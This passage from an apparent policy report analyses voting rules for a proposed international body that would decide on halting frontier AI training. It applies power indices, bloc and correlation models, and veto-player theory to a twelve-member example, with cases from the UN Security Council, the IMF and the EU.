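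An elected member of the Security Council that doesn't take part in a vote withholds a yes vote but cannot stop a resolution that has nine yes votes from other members. Algeria did not take part in the October 2024 vote that renewed the Council's mission in Western Sahara. This was the first such case since 2001, according to *Algeria’s non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

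The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Machover quotes, thought that members should have to attend but should be free to declare themselves neutral. An absent member can escape notice or find an excuse, but a member who openly abstains can be publicly criticized if the right answer was obvious. Bentham argued that when members are honestly in doubt, a large number of neutral votes shows that the assembly has not yet considered the question enough. His rule would suit a trigger body whose members are looking at ambiguous test results, but only if they put their reasons for abstaining on record. Otherwise, other members could not tell whether a government found the evidence unclear or was protecting a company. Zambia gave its reason when it abstained in the UN committee, citing a lack of secured funding for poorer countries to take part in the UN's next dialogue on AI governance.

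## Adjusting the calculation for alliances

Counting abstentions gives each member a third choice, but the calculation still assumes that members choose independently. Governments often vote with their allies. Klößner lists several reasons that scholars have given for correlated votes: shared or opposed preferences, strategy, tacit collusion, and common beliefs or standards. Kaniovski, in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, concluded that the US Supreme Court's voting record overwhelmingly refutes the assumption of independent votes.

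A calculation that accounts for alliances measures a posteriori power. It requires information that is not in the treaty, and the available models differ in how much of this information they require and in what they measure.

### Two blocs of five

Suppose that in the twelve-member example the United States and four allies always vote together, China and four partners do the same, and the other two states are unaligned. Each member has one vote, and a finding needs eight.

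The simplest model merges each bloc into one voter, so the body has four members with 5, 5, 1 and 1 votes. The American and Chinese blocs each have a veto, because if either votes no, the other members have only seven votes, which is too few to pass a decision. If both blocs vote yes, their ten votes are enough. The two unaligned states are therefore dummies, meaning their votes never change the result, even though the treaty gives every state an equal vote and grants no vetoes.

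If each bloc is equally likely to vote for or against, the body makes a finding 25% of the time, up from 19.4% when all twelve members vote independently, because reaching the quota now takes only two decisions. An unaligned state's chance of casting the deciding vote falls from 16.1% to zero.

Merging allies requires only a list of who is allied with whom. It is a good first check on a draft treaty because it shows who could block a finding if allies always voted together.

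### One or two defectors

The American bloc has exactly the five votes it needs to block. If one ally defects and votes yes with the seven members outside the bloc, the finding passes by eight votes to four. If one of the two unaligned states votes no, it takes two defectors to pass the finding, and if both vote no, it takes three. An ally that abstains does not count as a defector.

In the next table, the United States votes no, the Chinese bloc votes yes, and each of the four American allies independently has the same chance of defecting.

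| Chance that each ally defects | Finding blocked if both unaligned states vote yes | Finding blocked if the unaligned states toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 88.7% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 34.4% |

If a government needs all four of its allies to block a finding, and each defects only one time in ten, its veto fails in about a third of the cases where everyone else wants a finding. Such a government would have good reason to ask for a veto in the treaty as well.

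Imperfect loyalty also gives the unaligned states some power back. If the United States and China each vote by coin toss and each ally follows its leader 90% of the time, an unaligned state decides the result 6.4% of the time. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extended the Banzhaf measure to teams that are only partly united. The extended measure can be used to calculate, for example, how much more united the Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have had to be to match the Democrats' power to end a debate. Such a calculation for a trigger body needs an estimate of each ally's loyalty.

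### Power inside a bloc

A bloc can gain power while some of its members lose theirs. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) measures a member's power by multiplying its absolute Banzhaf measure in the bloc's internal vote by the bloc's measure in the whole body.

If the American bloc settles its position by majority vote, a member decides the internal vote when the other four split two to two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. The bloc decides the result whenever the Chinese bloc votes yes, or 50% of the time. Each member therefore decides the final result 18.8% of the time, compared with 16.1% if there were no blocs. All ten aligned states gain voting power, and the two unaligned states lose all of theirs. But if the United States tells its allies how to vote, it decides the result 50% of the time and they never do. A small ally should therefore care more about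 how its bloc makes decisions than about how strong the bloc is.

The rule itself can encourage blocs to form. Suppose there is only one bloc, it decides by majority vote, and all other members vote independently.

| Members in the bloc | Power of each bloc member | Power of each outsider | What the bloc can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 16.1% | 16.1% | Nothing |
| 3 | 24.0% | 15.2% | Nothing |
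| 5 | 29.0% | 11.7% | Block |
| 7 | 30.3% | 3.1% | Block |
| 9 | 27.3% | 0% | Pass or block |

Once five members have formed a bloc, each outsider's power has fallen to 11.7%. Five outsiders can each raise their power to 18.8% by forming a rival bloc, which also cuts the power of each member of the first bloc from 29.0% to 18.8%. A body designed for twelve independent members could therefore end up with two camps, even if its members had no strong alliances when they joined.

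Leech and Leech did similar calculations for a legislature of 100 members that decides by simple majority. With one bloc, the power of each member in it is greatest when the bloc has 13 members, at 18.8%, compared with about 8% if there are no blocs. Once the bloc has more than about 20 members, outsiders have almost no power. If there are two rival blocs, one with 40 members and the other of similar size, an independent member has more power than a member of either, because the independents' votes decide which bloc wins. Independents can't decide the outcome in the twelve-member example, since a finding needs both blocs and no one else.

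There is little evidence that politicians join blocs to gain this kind of power. In 1959 the political scientist William Riker studied deputies who changed party in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, and found no sign that they sought voting power. Leech and Leech consider the test inconclusive because Riker divided each party's Shapley–Shubik index equally among its deputies, which does not correctly measure a deputy's power, and because few of the moves involved the large parties.

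### A single European vote at the IMF

The IMF is the best-studied case of a possible merger. *Voting Power Implications of a Unified European Representation at the IMF* (Leech and Leech, 2005) replaced the 25 countries then in the European Union with a single member that had as many votes as the United States. It calculated power on the Board of Governors, where all 184 member countries sat, for ordinary decisions by simple majority.

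Before the change, the United States had 17.1% of the votes and 24.5% of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index. Afterwards, the United States and the European bloc each had 20.1% of the votes and 16.7% of the power. Every other country gained power, with Japan's share, for example, rising from 5.5% to 9.4%. For decisions that need 85% of the votes, the United States kept its veto and the European bloc gained one.

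The outsiders' gain comes partly from the merger and partly from the plan's cut in Europe's share of the votes, from 31.9% to 20.1%. Leech and Leech note that a European bloc that kept all its votes would have much more power than the United States. Allies in a trigger body would presumably keep all their votes when they formed a bloc, so outsiders could not expect the same benefit.

Whether a European country gained depended on how the bloc made its decisions:

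- If members had votes in proportion to their existing IMF votes and decided by simple majority, all 25 gained.
- If votes were proportional to the square root of population, only Belgium lost, and only slightly.
- If each country had one vote, the four largest lost.
- Under the EU Council's voting rule at the time, the large countries lost substantially. That rule required such large majorities that the bloc could seldom agree on a position.

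In 2005 Strand and Rapkin simulated regional blocs on the IMF's Executive Board, a smaller body that runs the Fund, using the existing voting weights and a simple majority. The United States had the most power in almost every scenario. A European bloc could dominate the United States unless the United States formed an Asia-Pacific bloc. Asian countries could not overtake the United States by combining their votes.

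Sedláček, in *Konsolidace zastoupení členských států Evropské unie v Mezinárodním měnovém fondu*, examined the European Commission's plan for a single euro-area seat on the IMF's board and concluded that spreading the countries over several groups would be more effective. One likely reason is that a director casts all the votes of the countries in its group, so a state that leads a mixed group can lose the other members' votes if it leaves to join its closest allies. In 2005 Belgium had 2.13% of the votes, but its director cast 5.15%, including those of Turkey and Kazakhstan.

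### Owen's a priori unions

Merging allies into a single voter ignores what happens inside the bloc. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a way to keep the individual members in the calculation. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (2024) explains that his model divides the members into "a priori unions", groups with political, economic or other affinities. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the resulting Owen value as the Shapley value applied twice, first between the groups and then within them.

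In the twelve-member example, each of the two blocs has half the power, and its five members share that half equally. Each aligned state therefore has 10% of the power, and the two unaligned states have none.

Owen's version of the Banzhaf measure, published in 1981, lets a member's own bloc split while the other blocs stay united. A member of the American bloc then decides the outcome when the Chinese bloc votes yes and exactly two of the six other states (its four partners and the two unaligned states) do too. The Chinese bloc and those six states can vote in 128 combinations, 15 of which meet this condition, so the member's power is 11.7%.

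Both versions need only a list of alliances, and they measure how much each member matters in an alliance it could still leave. But they give the United States and its smallest ally the same figure, since each has one vote, so they don't help measure leadership.

### Shared leanings

Votes can also be correlated without fixed blocs, as they are under Straffin's assumption that all members have the same unknown chance of voting yes. Petróczy and Csató chose the Shapley–Shubik index for the EU Council because they think support from some governments makes support from others more likely.

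Straffin also suggested a middle course, partial homogeneity, in which members of a group share a leaning but the groups are independent of each other. His example was Canada's rules for amending its constitution, where the four Atlantic provinces might judge an amendment by common values while Quebec and British Columbia each judged it independently. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, show that the correlation between two members of the same group is then one third, and that every number of yes votes within the group is equally likely. A group of five would vote unanimously a third of the time, so the tie is much weaker than in a bloc.

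The table applies each assumption to the twelve-member example.

| Assumption | Information needed | Unaligned state's chance of deciding | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve vote independently | The treaty | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Two perfectly loyal blocs | A list of allies | 0% | 25.0% |
| Allies follow their leader 90% of the time | A list of allies and their loyalty | 6.4% | 28.6% |
| Two groups of five, each with a shared leaning | A list of groups | 12.5% | 28.5% |
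| All twelve share one leaning | The treaty | 8.3% | 38.5% |

Any of these links makes a finding more likely, and an unaligned state less powerful, than if states voted independently. Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, reached a similar result for voting bodies in general. They simulated every voting game with up to six players and found that both standard indices tend to overstate power when votes are positively correlated. The Shapley–Shubik index was usually closer to a member's actual chance of having a swing, and it was also closer for the EU Council. They recommend the Banzhaf measure for designing a new body and the Shapley–Shubik index for analysing an existing one.

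Their method describes the votes using each member's chance of voting yes and the correlations among members, so ties can differ from pair to pair. This takes a lot of data. Twelve members have 12 individual chances and 66 pairwise correlations, and a full description that included larger groups would take 4,095 numbers. A new trigger body would have no past votes from which to estimate any of these numbers.

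### When a swing no longer measures influence

Counting swings can also give absurd results when votes are correlated. Suppose again that four allies each follow the United States 90% of the time. The United States then has a swing only 9.1% of the time, compared with 16.1% when everyone votes independently, so by this measure gaining four loyal followers would make it weaker.

*Discussion topic*, a note on a subject Felsenthal and Machover raised at a 2007 workshop, gives a more extreme example. Five members decide by simple majority, but they agree so often that votes of three to two never happen. No member has a swing, yet the members plainly influence the result. The note argues that the swing count is still a good measure for a member that votes independently, even if the others do not, so the figures above for unaligned states are sound.

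*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure for members whose votes are linked. A member's prediction value is the probability that a motion passes when that member votes yes, minus the probability that it passes when the member votes no. In the example with 90% loyalty, a finding passes 53.3% of the time when the United States votes yes and 3.9% of the time when it votes no, so the American prediction value is 49.4 percentage points.

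This is a fair measure of American influence if the allies copy the United States. But each ally has a prediction value of 42.6%, even though changing its own vote would change the result only 8.6% of the time. Koster and colleagues accept that the measure captures how informative a member's vote is, which is the same as influence only if the member votes independently. Past votes can be used to estimate the probabilities, as in the study's application to the Dutch parliament, but they cannot show who followed whom.

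Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo (2018), in *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, include the direction of influence in their model. When a member leaves a coalition, it takes part of its followers' weight with it. If the United States took half a vote from each of its four allies, a coalition would lose three votes instead of one when the United States left, and the US Banzhaf measure would rise from 16.1% to 26.9%. The result depends on the estimates of influence. For the EU, Acharya and colleagues estimated influence from migration between countries, which seems a weak guide to how governments vote.

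An index built on likely coalitions can also misrepresent who is able to block a decision. Petróczy describes a 2008 study by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues that gave more weight to coalitions of IMF members with regional and economic ties. For decisions needing 85% of the votes, the group led by the Netherlands ranked as more powerful than the United States, although only the United States could block such a decision alone.

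### Estimating alliances from UN votes

A trigger body's designers would have to look elsewhere for evidence of alliances. One simple test, which Penrose used in 1952, can detect blocs from vote totals alone, though it can't identify their members. The test squares the difference between the yes and no votes, then divides by the number of voters. If everyone votes independently by coin toss, the average result over many votes is 1. A body with two loyal blocs of five states and two unaligned states would average 4.3. According to Le Breton and colleagues, Penrose found an average well above 1 across 26 American presidential elections and concluded that people had voted in blocs.

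*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), by Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, uses the UN General Assembly's long voting record to place each country on a single scale, year by year. Two countries can agree more often in one year than in another just because different resolutions came up, so the study uses resolutions that recurred in the same form to keep the scale constant. The scale mainly reflects how countries stand towards the international order led by the United States. It could help identify likely members of the two blocs, but it doesn't measure how often a country votes with its bloc.

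Most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a country gives up little by voting with an ally. A vote on a halt could close a country's own data centres or leave it exposed to a dangerous system, and either would be a much stronger reason to vote against its allies.

The record on AI is also short. The Assembly adopted its first AI resolution in March 2024 without a vote, so there is no voting record to analyse. The United States and the European Union both objected to Russia's draft in November 2026. But Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that two months earlier, Finland and Norway had led a declaration by 22 countries that called for mandatory testing of frontier AI systems before deployment and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The United States, China and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

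Finland and Norway are American allies in NATO, so a model based on military alliances would probably put them in the American bloc. This is only one declaration, and signing one also requires little of a country, but its subject is much closer to a trigger body's work than that of most UN votes. The United States and China also took the same side on it.

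## Adding preferences with veto-player analysis

Alliances are only a rough guide to what governments want. Veto-player theory starts from the governments' preferences. An analyst identifies the members whose agreement is necessary, places them on a scale according to their preferences, and works out which changes all of them would accept.

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out veto-player theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and developed it in a book, *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Institutional veto players get this power from a constitution, as the US president, House and Senate do. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, each of which can usually stop a bill by threatening to leave. Under the two-veto rule in the twelve-member example, the United States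 and China would be institutional veto players. The other ten states would form a collective veto player, because a finding also needs six of their votes.

### Which standards can change

Suppose the United States and China must both agree to any change in how much evidence a halt requires. The standard of evidence ranges from 0, where suspicion is enough, to 10, where near-certain proof is necessary. The United States wants a standard of 8 and China wants 6. Between any two standards, each country prefers the one closer to what it wants.

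If the existing standard is 7, the United States wants to raise it and China wants to lower it, so it stays at 7. The same is true of every standard from 6 to 8. This range is the unanimity core, the set of points that nobody can change when all the veto players must agree.

If the existing standard is 9, both governments want a lower one. The United States prefers anything between 7 and 9, because those standards are closer than 9 to its ideal point of 8. China prefers anything between 3 and 9. The winset of the status quo, which is the range that all the veto players prefer to it, therefore lies between 7 and 9. In general, a player whose ideal point is *i* prefers everything between the status quo *s* and 2*i* − *s*, the point equally far away on the other side of *i*.

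The table adds a third veto player, first at 7 and then at 2.

| Existing standard | Possible changes, United States and China only | With a third veto player at 7 | With a third veto player at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 |
| 7 | None | None | None |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | None |
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 3 |

The veto player at 7 makes no difference, because any change that suits both the United States and China also suits a government between them. Tsebelis calls this absorption. His 1995 rule covered only veto players with identical positions, but *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) extended it to any player located between the others. The veto player at 2 widens the core to everything from 2 to 8, which blocks more change than adding ten veto players between 6 and 8 would.

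For example, when French President Mitterrand had to govern with a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, which are laws made by the government. The majority then passed the same measures through Parliament, where the president had no veto. If the president had belonged to the majority, his right to refuse would have made no difference.

Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps. He lists the institutions whose agreement the rules require, replaces any institution that a stable coalition controls with the parties in that coalition, and then drops every absorbed player, meaning one whose veto blocks nothing the others would not block. Under the eight-vote rule, no single member is a veto player, because eight votes are available without it. If the same eight members always formed the majority and never sought votes elsewhere, each of the eight would be a veto player.

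The European Union, by contrast, reduced the number of veto players in 1987, when the Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting. Until then, unanimity had made every government a veto player. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments that gave up their vetoes also wanted the single market, so the new voting rule was probably not the only cause.

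### Trading one issue for another

Governments that cannot agree to change treaty terms one at a time may agree to change them together. Suppose the treaty also fixes how long a halt lasts. The United States wants three months and China wants six, and a month matters as much to each of them as one point on the evidence scale. The existing treaty sets the standard at 6 and the length at three months. Neither term can change alone, because China would refuse a higher standard and the United States would refuse a longer halt.

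The United States and China would both prefer a package with a standard of 7.5 and a length of four months to the existing treaty. On a graph with the two issues as its axes, the United States is 2 units from the existing treaty and 1.1 from the package, while China is 3 units from the treaty and 2.5 from the package. Negotiators would miss this bargain if they put each clause to a separate vote.

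### The power to propose

If the standard starts at 9, the veto players would accept anything between 7 and 9, and whichever of them makes the proposal can choose within that range. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the United States would propose 8, its ideal, while China would propose just above 7, the lowest standard the United States would accept. A chair with no veto but the sole right to propose could propose 7.5 and have it accepted.

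The worse the status quo is for the other players, the more the proposer can get. If the status quo were 10, the United States would accept anything above 6, so China could get almost exactly what it wants. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" is a more general term than "status quo", because failure to agree may lead to something other than the present policy. Suppose the standard lapsed every five years and fell to 0 unless the members renewed or replaced it. Both governments would then prefer any other standard on the scale. No standard would be stuck for more than five years, but whichever government had the right to propose would get its ideal standard.

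Tsebelis argues that Congress has this advantage in American lawmaking because it writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. Writing the first draft gives little power if others can rewrite it before the vote. When the Clinton administration sent Congress a draft health-care law, the committees considered so many contradictory changes that the plan collapsed.

### When a veto makes no difference to a finding

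A finding is a yes–no decision, so members cannot adjust it, but they can demand different standards of proof. Suppose each member votes yes when the evidence, measured on the same scale, reaches that member's standard. If the evidence is at 7, China votes yes and the United States votes no. At 5 both vote no, and at 8 both vote yes. China would block a finding only when the United States would too, so the Chinese veto never changes the result.

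The United States and China switch roles when the body votes on lifting a halt. If later tests bring the evidence down to 7, the United States votes to lift the halt and China votes to keep it. The halt ends only when the evidence falls below 6. Between 6 and 8, the same range as the core, training therefore continues if there is no halt and stays stopped if there is one.

With twelve members, the quota also matters. Suppose the ten other states have standards of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7 and 9, and lifting a halt requires the same majority as starting one.

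| Rule | Evidence needed to start a halt | Evidence must fall below this to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes | 5 | 5 |
| Eight votes | 5 | 4 |
| Nine votes | 6 | 3 |
| Eight votes, including the United States and China | 8 | 4 |
| All twelve votes | 9 | 1 |

Under the two-veto rule, the American veto raises the evidence needed for a halt from 5 to 8, while the Chinese veto doesn't change it. Neither veto affects the decision to lift a halt, because five of the other states have standards of 4 or less and would oppose lifting it for longer than China would. Yet the power indices give the United States and China equal shares, because the treaty gives them equal rights.

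China would still have reason to want its veto. If a new American government lowered its standard from 8 to 4, China would become the harder of the two to convince, and its veto would keep the evidence needed at 6 instead of 5.

A government may also leave its veto unused because the threat is enough, as often happens in the Security Council. If the others never called a vote on evidence at 7, the record would show no American or Chinese vetoes, even though only the American threat had prevented a halt. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs evidence of what each government would have accepted.

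### Controlling what goes to the vote

A member or official without a veto can decide the outcome of a yes–no vote by choosing what is voted on. Suppose both governments accept the evidence and want a halt, the United States for three months and China for six, as before. The alternative is no halt. The United States would accept any halt shorter than six months, and China any halt shorter than twelve.

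If the technical secretariat, the body's permanent staff, wants a twelve-month halt and only it can propose one, it can propose just under six months and win both votes. That is almost twice as long as the United States wanted. If the United States could make the proposal, the halt would last three months. A treaty that fixed the length in advance, or let members amend the proposal, would take the choice of length away from the secretariat.

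If only the secretariat can bring a case, it can also block any finding by refusing to bring one. This makes it a veto player by Tsebelis's definition, even though it has no vote. Letting any member bring a case would remove that power.

Someone who can choose both the question and the voters has even more influence. Tsebelis argues that a president who alone can call a referendum can use it, or the threat of it, to get round the usual veto players. Similarly, a secretary-general could get round a council's vetoes if he or she could take a finding to an assembly that decides by majority. A leader who uses this power risks misjudging the voters, as Charles de Gaulle did when he lost a referendum in 1969.

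### What a secretariat can do when governments disagree

A secretariat can influence policy by interpreting the agreed standard as well as by making proposals. Suppose its interpretation stands unless the United States and China agree to overturn it. They will never agree to overturn an interpretation between 6 and 8. If a third veto player at 2 also had to agree, the secretariat could choose anything from 2 to 8. Disagreement among governments therefore gives the secretariat more freedom. The secretariat would lose that freedom if a single government could strike down its decisions, as in the MIRI draft.

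Tsebelis points to the European Court of Justice, which made its most important decisions while the member states needed unanimity to pass laws. Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett found that the court became less active after qualified majority voting began. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament. Courts and central banks have legal protections that a new secretariat might lack, so its staff may be less bold than these cases suggest.

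Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell expect nearly the opposite. They compared the United States with Britain and argued that a presidential system, which has more veto players, produces very detailed laws that leave officials little discretion. Tsebelis replies that veto players do try to restrict officials, but can write detailed rules only if they agree on the details. If the United States and China could agree only on the words "dangerous capability", the secretariat would have a lot of room to interpret them.

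### Ratifiers and companies

A government negotiating a standard may need someone else's agreement at home. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, so the senator who would cast the last necessary vote can matter more than the president. If changes to the standard also need this consent and that senator's ideal is 9.5, the core grows from 6–8 to 6–9.5. The two governments could have lowered the existing standard of 9 on their own, but now it cannot change, because the senator would accept only a higher one. A senator with an ideal of 7 would not have changed the core.

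Ratifiers of this kind affect whether a country joins a treaty or accepts an amendment. They would not normally vote on each finding unless domestic law required their approval for a halt.

Companies are harder to classify. Tsebelis accepts that powerful interest groups can be veto players in their own policy areas, and mentions countries where wage policy needs the agreement of both employers and workers. An AI developer would be a veto player if a finding depended on tests that only it could run, or if the government could not enforce a halt without its help. If the government could compel the developer to cooperate, the developer would be a lobby. It might then persuade the government to move from 8 to 9, but also treating it as a separate veto player would count its influence twice.

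### How well the theory has done in tests

The best-known test of veto-player theory is in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999). It covered laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991, using an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. The results supported the theory's predictions that governments produce fewer significant laws when their parties are further apart, and more when they last longer or differ more from the previous government.

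The sample included only 75 significant laws. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, point out that distance had a statistically significant effect for all governments together, but when Tsebelis separated them by type, the effect remained significant only for minimal winning cabinets. These are coalitions that hold a majority but would lose it if any party left.

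Angelova and colleagues ran a much larger test. They coded more than 1,000 country reports and collected about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in thirteen countries over twenty years. They used election manifestos to place the parties on a left–right scale, then measured the distance between the two parties furthest apart in each government. Across all governments, this distance had no clear effect on the number of reforms. In minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 to 14 a year as the distance rose from its smallest to its largest value.

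That is fairly good evidence for the theory when each party's agreement is necessary, as it would be in a trigger body whose members had formal vetoes. But the study counted reforms by national governments, which pass many laws every year, whereas a trigger body might vote on a handful of findings in a decade. Governments introduced between a fifth and a quarter more reforms in recession years. An AI accident might likewise change what governments would accept, even if the same parties still had vetoes.

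Other tests have had mixed results:

- Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labour-market reforms in twenty industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000 and found that veto players limited how far ministers could use their control of proposals.
- Tsebelis and Chang found smaller budget changes in 19 rich countries when veto players were further apart.
- Conley and Bekafigo found only a marginal effect on significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000.
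- Boockmann found no support for the theory in the ratification of 52 international labour conventions by 17 democracies.

Boockmann's result is the most relevant to domestic ratifiers, and it is a reason to be cautious about using their number and positions to predict whether a country would join a halt treaty. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, a study of constitutional amendments in 94 democracies, found that easy amendment rules were necessary for significant change but did not guarantee it. Similarly, a treaty that is easy to amend could stay unchanged if its members are content with it.

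Data on government deficits helped to test the theory against a rival. Some economists argued that countries with many veto players run high deficits because nobody takes responsibility for the total. Tsebelis predicted instead that such countries would keep whatever deficits they already had. Robert Franzese found this pattern, with high debt and deficits persisting in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Many veto players can protect a cautious policy as well as a reckless one, so in a trigger body whose standard is stuck at 3, the vetoes would protect an early halt.

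### Objections and replies

Critics say the theory often counts the wrong players. Tsebelis treats every party in a government as a veto player, even one the others don't need for a majority. Kaare Strøm objects that such a surplus party has little reason to resign and cannot bring the government down if it does. Tsebelis replies that ignoring a partner is politically damaging and that the coalition presumably included it for a reason. The weak results for oversized coalitions support Strøm's objection.

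There is a similar dispute about minority governments. Tsebelis argues that they usually sit near the political centre and control the parliamentary agenda, so they can find support on either side. Curini and Zucchini instead counted the opposition parties that supported a minority government as veto players, and the theory's predictions improved considerably.

Formal vetoes in a treaty are easier to count than the companies, allies and influential officials who might also be able to block a halt. An analyst who adds a veto player whenever a proposal fails can explain every failure without being able to predict any. Tsebelis leaves these additional players out of broad comparisons because he assumes their effects cancel out over many issues, but he accepts that a study of a single case must identify them all. A designer would have to list them before the first vote and explain why a halt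 would need each one's agreement.

American lawmaking shows another problem with counting veto players. David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that major laws usually need support from both parties either way, because ending a filibuster, a delaying tactic in the Senate, takes 60 of the 100 votes. This explanation is plausible, but it means that counting veto players by which party controls each institution can miss a procedural rule that matters more.

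Preferences are even harder to establish than vetoes. Angelova and colleagues had to approximate the status quo by averaging governments' positions over the previous four years. They also note that parties want votes and office as well as policies, so an opposition party may reject a proposal it prefers to the status quo. A government in a trigger body might likewise vote against a finding it thought correct, because a rival had proposed it.

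Governments also have reason to misstate what they want, so their public statements are weak evidence of their positions. In the example that starts from a standard of 9, China offers the United States just over 7. If American diplomats could convince China that their ideal was 8.5 instead of 8, China would expect them to refuse anything below 8 and would offer slightly more than 8. The United States would then get almost exactly its true ideal.

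Tsebelis accepts that exact predictions require knowing both the veto players' preferences and the status quo. When the status quo is unknown, the theory can still predict what will happen on average, because veto players who are far apart will block most changes from any starting point. The designer of a trigger body can likewise test a draft against several plausible sets of positions. In the twelve-member example, moving the American standard from 8 to 4 changed which veto mattered, so a draft that looked acceptable only with the United States at 4 would depend on who wins American elections.

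The veto players may not stay the same either. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that parties are more likely to form a coalition if together they control a strong veto institution, such as an upper house that can reject bills outright. They also found that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish such an institution if its majority often differs from the government's. The strong upper houses that survive may therefore be the ones that seldom obstruct the government, so it is risky to judge the effect of a strong veto from them. Members of a treaty body might likewise weaken or abolish a veto that repeatedly stopped well-supported findings. But if the veto's holder could also block any amendment to the treaty, the other members might have to leave and set up a new body.

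## Whether power indices mislead the people who design institutions

Power indices and veto-player analysis can give different results for the same body. The indices give the United States and China equal power under the two-veto rule in the twelve-member example. But if the United States demands stronger evidence than China does, only the American veto affects when a halt starts. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about which method to trust, mostly using the example of the Council of the European Union.

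### The case against the indices

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996) argued in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* that indices overstate the power of governments with extreme views and understate the power of those in the centre. In their example, seven governments have one vote each and are numbered from 1 (wants the least European integration) to 7 (wants the most). A law needs five votes. Five governments can be chosen from seven in 21 ways, and an index gives each government an equal share of power, 14.3%.

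Most of those 21 coalitions could never form if governments vote for whatever they prefer to the status quo. For example, any change that governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 all prefer would also suit government 5, which stands between 4 and 6, so it would vote yes too. Only the coalitions 1 to 5, 2 to 6, and 3 to 7 have no such gap. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, while 1 and 7 belong to one each.

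Garrett and Tsebelis thought power indices conflicted with what people knew about Europe. Germany and the United Kingdom each had ten Council votes at the time, so an index gave them equal power, although most observers described the United Kingdom as isolated. An index also treated Austria, Finland and Sweden, which had just joined, as no more likely to side with Germany than with the United Kingdom.

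Their other objection was that indices leave out the power to make proposals that are hard to amend. Under one EU procedure, the European Commission proposed a law, and the Council could accept it by a qualified majority but amend it only unanimously. Suppose the status quo is what government 1 wants, and the Commission wants more integration than any government does. The Commission needs the votes of governments 3 to 7. Government 3 prefers any policy between the positions of governments 1 and 5 to the status quo, so the Commission can propose something just short of government 5's position and get it passed. If every government had to agree, policy would stay at government 1's position.

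An index of power within the Council of Ministers could not have explained the outcome of a 1989 law on exhaust emissions from small cars. The European Parliament wanted tighter limits than the Council had agreed, and threatened to reject the Council's text. The law would then have failed, because the Council was too divided to overrule Parliament. The Commission gave way and adopted Parliament's limits. The Council could then change them only unanimously, and at least three governments supported them, so a reluctant majority passed the law.

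### The defence: rules for governments nobody knows yet

The *Journal of Theoretical Politics* published a debate on the question in 1999. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) called the problems with indices "congenital". They wanted scholars to use non-cooperative game theory, which works out each player's best move at each step of a procedure.

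In *Relevance of Voting Power*, Lane and Berg (1999) replied that cooperative game theory, which studies the coalitions players can form, is the best way to analyse the consequences of a constitution. In *Why Power Indices for Assessing European Union Decision-Making?*, Holler and Widgrén (1999) compared a voting rule to an incomplete contract, whose signatories agree on how they will decide but not on what they will decide. Models that place governments on a policy scale suit complete contracts, where the issues are already known.

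Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, defended the indices but thought these allies had weakened their own case. In their view, the Banzhaf measure needs no game theory because it is the probability that a member's vote decides the result. They argued that a constitution should be judged from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing whom they will favour. They reasoned that governments and their alliances keep changing, so it would be wrong to fit lasting rules to present preferences. Britain and Spain, for example, might be far apart on fishing but close on the next issue.

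They also found a flaw in the seven-government example. Garrett and Tsebelis ruled out gaps among the governments voting yes but not among those voting no. If each government votes for the proposal when it is closer to its ideal than the status quo, and against it otherwise, all the yes votes come from one end of the scale and all the no votes from the other. The coalition of 2 to 6 then cannot form either, because 1 and 7 would not both vote no. The table shows each government's share of power, based on how many of the remaining coalitions it belongs to.

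| Governments | Power index | Three coalitions | Two coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 14.3% each | 6.7% each | 10% each |
| 2 and 6 | 14.3% each | 13.3% each | 10% each |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 14.3% each | 20% each | 20% each |

The correction narrows the gap between the centre and the extremes but doesn't close it. Garrett and Tsebelis were right that a government near the centre has more influence when everyone's position is known and stable.

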